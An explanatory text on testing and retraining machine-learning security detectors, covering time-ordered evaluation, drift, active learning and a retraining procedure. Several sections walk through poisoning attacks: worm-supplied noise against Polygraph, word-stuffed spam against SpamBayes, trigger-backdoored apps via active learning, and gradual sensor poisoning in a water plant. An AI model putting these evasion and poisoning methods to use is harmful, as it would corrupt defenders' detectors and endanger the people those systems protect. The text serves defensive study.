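Developers often test a detector by dividing their data at random into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, and repeating this until each part has been the test once. With malware, this lets the detector train on programs that are newer than some of those it is tested on. Malware comes in families of similar programs, and a random split usually puts some members of every family into the training data. In real use, the detector will face new families that appeared after its training data was collected.

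Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that such tests had inflated published results, which included F1 scores as high as 0.99. F1 combines *precision*, the share of flagged apps that are malicious, with *recall*, the share of malicious apps that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended *TESSERACT*, tested two well-known detectors on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018:

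| Detector | Random ten-part test | Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2018 | Same, with monthly retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (weighted features) | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.82 |

The last two columns show *area under time* (AUT), which averages each pair of neighbouring months and then averages the results. For N months with scores F(1) to F(N), the formula is:

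AUT = [(F(1) + F(2))/2 + … + (F(N − 1) + F(N))/2] / (N − 1)

Monthly scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 give an AUT of 0.6. A single average can hide a steep decline, so a team should also look at shorter periods. Without retraining, Drebin's AUT was 0.75 over the first three months and 0.14 over the last three.

Kan and colleagues set three conditions for a fair test:

1. Every training example must be older than every test example.
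2. The malicious and harmless apps in each test period must date from the same time. If the harmless apps are newer, a detector can score well just by recognizing recent Android functions.
3. The test set must contain a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10% for Android apps in those years.

The third condition matters because F1 depends on how common malware is. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. Its F1 score is 0.71 if 10% of the apps are malicious and 0.89 if 90% are. A team should also train with only the labels available on the training date, since scanners may not flag a file until months after it appears.

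Later studies have followed this approach over longer periods. *DRMD* (2025) uses the same three conditions, and *LAMDA* (2025) tests detectors on apps from as late as 2025. In Kamol and colleagues' tests, one standard detector's F1 score was about 92% on apps from its training period, 40% on somewhat later ones and 36% on much later ones, with large differences from year to year. The labels alone don't seem to explain such declines, because *AndroTruth* (2025), which takes its labels from experts' technical reports, also found that sorting malware into families was much harder when the tests followed time order than when they split the data randomly.

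In the latest period of Kamol and colleagues' tests, the detector still gave a random malicious app a higher score than a random harmless one 84% of the time, down from 98%. Part of the fall in F1 may therefore come from an outdated threshold, which a team could adjust with relatively few recent labels.

Some detectors age much more slowly. Kan and colleagues trained one on three months of Windows programs, and its AUT over the next 21 months was 0.80. Another, for PDF files, scored 0.97 over ten weeks, which may be too short a time to show much drift. A team should measure how fast its own detector ages before deciding how often to retrain it.

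### What retraining gains and costs

Monthly retraining recovered most of what Drebin had lost, but it required a label for every new app. Kan and colleagues also tried *active learning*, in which experts label only the apps that the detector is least sure about:

| Apps labelled each month | Labels over 48 months | Drebin's AUT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 |
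| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 |

About 42 labels a month brought nearly half the improvement of labelling everything, which would have taken about 138 labels a day. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can manage 80 a day.

The detector can instead label new files itself, which takes fewer resources. *ADAPT* (2025), which uses this approach, warns that planted files can make the detector repeat and reinforce its own mistakes. Such methods may withstand some random label errors, but the paper describes defending them against targeted poisoning as an open problem.

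Frequent retraining keeps up with opponents but also gives them more chances to plant data. Suppose drift raises a filter's error rate by one percentage point a month until the next retraining. The average rise is then half a point with monthly retraining and six points with yearly retraining. If a spammer has a 10% chance of getting poison past the checks at each retraining, the chance of at least one success in a year is 72% with monthly retraining (1 − 0.9^12) and 10% with yearly retraining.

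Retraining less often also carries a risk, because a poisoned model stays in use longer. If the next retraining removes the poison, a successful attack lasts a month with monthly retraining and a year with yearly retraining. A team can retrain every week using only data that are at least two weeks old, which keeps the model fairly fresh and leaves time to discover a hijacked account before its data are used.

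Another approach is to retrain only when a drift detector raises an alarm. This avoids unnecessary retraining, but an opponent who can set off the alarm can influence when the model takes in new data. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares this approach with retraining on a schedule and not retraining at all.

### A worm that supplied its own noise

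An early attack targeted Polygraph, a system that generated signatures for recognizing worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. Polygraph collected suspicious network traffic and searched it for strings of bytes that were common to copies of a worm but rare in ordinary traffic. Its developers reported that it still worked when 80% of the suspicious traffic was ordinary noise.

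In 2006, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, showed how a worm could supply noise that was much more harmful:

1. Each time the worm sends a copy of itself, it also sends a harmless fake to the same computer. Both come from an infected machine, so Polygraph collects both.
2. The fake lacks the bytes that the worm needs to break in, but it shares several random strings with the copy sent alongside it.
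3. Polygraph groups traffic by the rarest shared strings. It therefore tends to pair each copy with its own fake and writes a signature from random strings that the next copy won't contain.
4. The fakes also include fragments of common web requests. Polygraph's statistical signatures then have to flag ordinary traffic or miss the worm.

Polygraph produced three types of signature, and the attack succeeded fully only if all three were useless. With one fake per copy, or 50% noise, this happened in 44% of runs in one experiment and 20% in another. With two fakes per copy, the rates were 62% and 85%. Perdisci and colleagues write that 50% noise was enough in a majority of cases, which is true of most of the signature types separately but not of all three together. Even so, the reported tolerance of 80% noise was a misleading guide to how Polygraph would cope with an opponent, because it came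 from noise that nobody had designed.

### Spam with the right label

Polygraph treated the worm's fakes as suspicious, although they were harmless traffic. In the 2008 attack on SpamBayes, all the labels were correct. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues described this attack in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They considered an organization that regularly retrains its filter, for instance weekly, on all the mail it receives. The attackers could only send messages, all of which the organization labelled as spam.

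The attackers filled their messages with ordinary words. Apart from an adjustment for rare words, SpamBayes scores each word as follows:

spam score = share of spam with the word / (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

Attack messages change a rare word's spam score much more than a common word's, because clean mail contains fewer examples of the rare word. Suppose a word appears in 5 of 5,000 spam messages and 50 of 5,000 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.1%/(0.1% + 1%), or about 0.09. If 101 attack messages all contain the word, it appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to about 0.68. A word that appears in 100 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones also starts at about 0.09, but the same attack raises its score only to about 0.16.

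The attackers controlled 1% of the training messages and made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Each of their messages contained up to 90,000 different words. When these messages made up 2% of the training data, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail, so a limit on message length would have made this version of the attack much harder.

In a second attack, the attackers tried to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. They sent 300 spam messages containing words they guessed the expected message would include. When they guessed 30% of the words in each target message correctly, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets.

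Nelson and colleagues tried a defence that rejects any training message that makes the filter less accurate. In a small test, it caught every message from the first attack and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It couldn't tell the second attack's messages from ordinary spam, because that attack targeted a bid that hadn't arrived yet and so wasn't in the test mail.

Large filters have since faced attacks on their labels too, as when spammers reported spam to Gmail as "not spam".

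### Malware that analysts are meant to inspect

Active learning gives opponents another way to poison training data, because they can make files that the selection method is likely to choose. Yang and colleagues studied a company whose drift detector ranks new files by how much they differ from the training data. Analysts inspect the 500 most unusual files, and the company retrains on the most unusual ones. Attackers add a trigger to harmless programs and upload them to a platform from which the company collects files. The analysts correctly label these programs harmless, so the classifier may learn to associate the trigger with harmless files. The attackers then add the same trigger to malware to try to get it past the classifier.

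The attackers knew only 10% of the original training data. When they planted 4,000 apps and changed up to 50 features in each Android app, about 88% of malware with the trigger passed the classifier. But the same changes got about 72% past an unpoisoned classifier. When the attackers could change 500 features, about 99% passed without any poisoning, so poisoning could add almost nothing. The researchers assumed that every new training file came from the attackers, which probably makes poisoning look more effective than it would be in a normal stream of files.

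Malware must also stay out of the 500 files that analysts inspect, and adding more poisoned files sometimes made this harder. Some drift detectors use a network that compresses each file into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. To tell many similar planted files apart, the network may spread them out, away from ordinary harmless files. In one series of Windows tests, raising the number of planted files from 100 to 1,000 doubled the distance between malware with the trigger and the centre of the harmless files. In a larger network the distance hardly changed, so this effect isn't reliable protection.

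Labels from another classifier bring a different risk. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) considers a detector that trains on disguised malware labelled by a second classifier. If the second classifier recognizes all of the malware, the detector learns to detect it despite the disguise, but if the second classifier misses all of it, every disguised file enters the training set labelled as harmless. Training on malware whose disguise fools both classifiers therefore poisons the detector instead of improving it. Experts can check a random sample to estimate how often this happens.

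### Sensors that change slowly

Teams that monitor industrial plants retrain their attack detectors because normal readings change over time. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) studies neural networks that predict sensor readings and raise an alarm when the real readings stay too far from the predictions. The monitoring team retrains such a network only on readings that raised no alarm, which seems a sensible precaution.

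An attacker who controls one sensor can evade a detector that is retrained on its readings by changing them gradually. Suppose the detector accepts water levels within 10 cm of the expected level, and retraining resets the expected level to the latest accepted reading. If the attacker shifts the reading by another 8 cm before each retraining, after ten retrainings the detector will accept a reading that is wrong by 80 cm. The tank could then overflow without triggering an alarm.

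Kravchik and colleagues simulated seven attacks with data from a small water-treatment plant built for research. When the detector examined two readings at a time, all seven succeeded after 1 to 11 poisoned sequences of readings. When it examined 30 at a time, six succeeded, after 5 to 39 sequences. This longer window only slightly reduced the detector's ability to catch ordinary attacks. Using two detectors with different windows helped more. On artificial signals, one attack needed 8 poisoned sequences against the first detector, 5 against the second and 62 against both together.

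These attackers knew the detector's parameters and retraining schedule, and nobody tested the attack on a working plant. Adding a drift detector may not be enough either. *Learn to Adapt* (2022) describes an attacker who changes sensor readings so slowly that neither the intrusion detector nor the drift detector raises an alarm.

### What the 2025 guidance recommends

In May 2025, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance that divides the risks to AI data into three areas. Supply-chain risk covers bad data and models from outside suppliers, whether or not the faults are deliberate. Maliciously modified data covers poisoning, although that section also discusses accidental problems such as duplicate and missing records. Data drift covers changes in a model's input once the model is in use. A malware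 detector that trains on submitted files faces all three risks because the files come from outsiders, including opponents, and reflect recent changes in malware.

The water-plant attack was slow because an abrupt change would have set off the alarm. It is therefore an exception to the guidance's rule of thumb that drift is slow and attacks are abrupt.

To counter poisoning, the agencies recommend anomaly detection to remove suspicious data before training. This may well stop crude attacks, such as messages with 90,000 different words, but it is much weaker against poison designed to look normal. Koh and colleagues' poison passed five outlier filters, and Kravchik and colleagues kept only poison that raised no alarm.

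Removing anomalies can also keep a malware detector out of date. A new family of malware looks unusual because the detector hasn't seen it before, which is why the company studied by Yang and colleagues adds unusual files to its training set. Accepting such files automatically makes poisoning easier, though, so it is safer to set them aside until someone has checked where they came from and what they do.

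The agencies' more useful advice is that a team must verify and validate its system each time it adds data or user feedback, and must protect that material as carefully as the original training data. In all four attacks, the harmful data arrived through the normal process for learning from new examples.

### A retraining procedure

The office could retrain its filter as follows:

1. **Hold back new data.** Store new messages separately, with their source and arrival time, and wait two weeks before training on them. In the meantime, users can report hijacked accounts and specialists can check a random sample of labels. If drift costs one percentage point a month, the delay costs about half a point. When a new scam is spreading quickly, the office can block it with a temporary rule instead of rushing it into the training set.
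2. **Cap each source's influence.** Suppose the limit is 20 messages per account at each retraining. A spammer with one account can then plant only 20 of the 50 messages in the earlier example, and needs three accounts to plant them all. The office should count accounts that seem to belong to the same person as one source, and limit message length as well. A cap won't stop someone with hundreds of unrelated accounts.
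3. **Compare the new model with older ones.** Run the new and current filters on both trusted sets and read the messages that they classify differently. If they disagree on 30 of 2,000 messages, someone can read all 30. The trusted sets should include mail that an opponent might want to block, such as bids and supplier invoices. The office should also compare the new filter with one from a year ago. In the water-tank example, each retraining changed the accepted level by only 8 cm, but a comparison with the first model would have shown the full 80 cm.
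4. **Release it gradually.** Let the new filter classify a copy of the incoming mail while the current one still makes the decisions. This gives staff a chance to notice problems that the trusted sets missed, such as a sudden rise in blocked mail from one customer.
5. **Keep a way back.** Save several earlier filters, along with a list of the data behind each one. The latest saved filter may not be enough, because an attacker may have planted the poison several retrainings ago. The office should practise the switch, and expect an older filter to miss some recent spam until it has built a clean replacement.

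The office can choose the waiting time and the cap by replaying last year's mail in time order, using only the messages and labels available at each date. It should run the replay once with the real mail and once with poison added by a colleague who knows the procedure. If a two-week wait catches most of the poison and lowers accuracy by half a point, while a two-month wait catches little more and lowers accuracy by two points, two weeks is the better choice.
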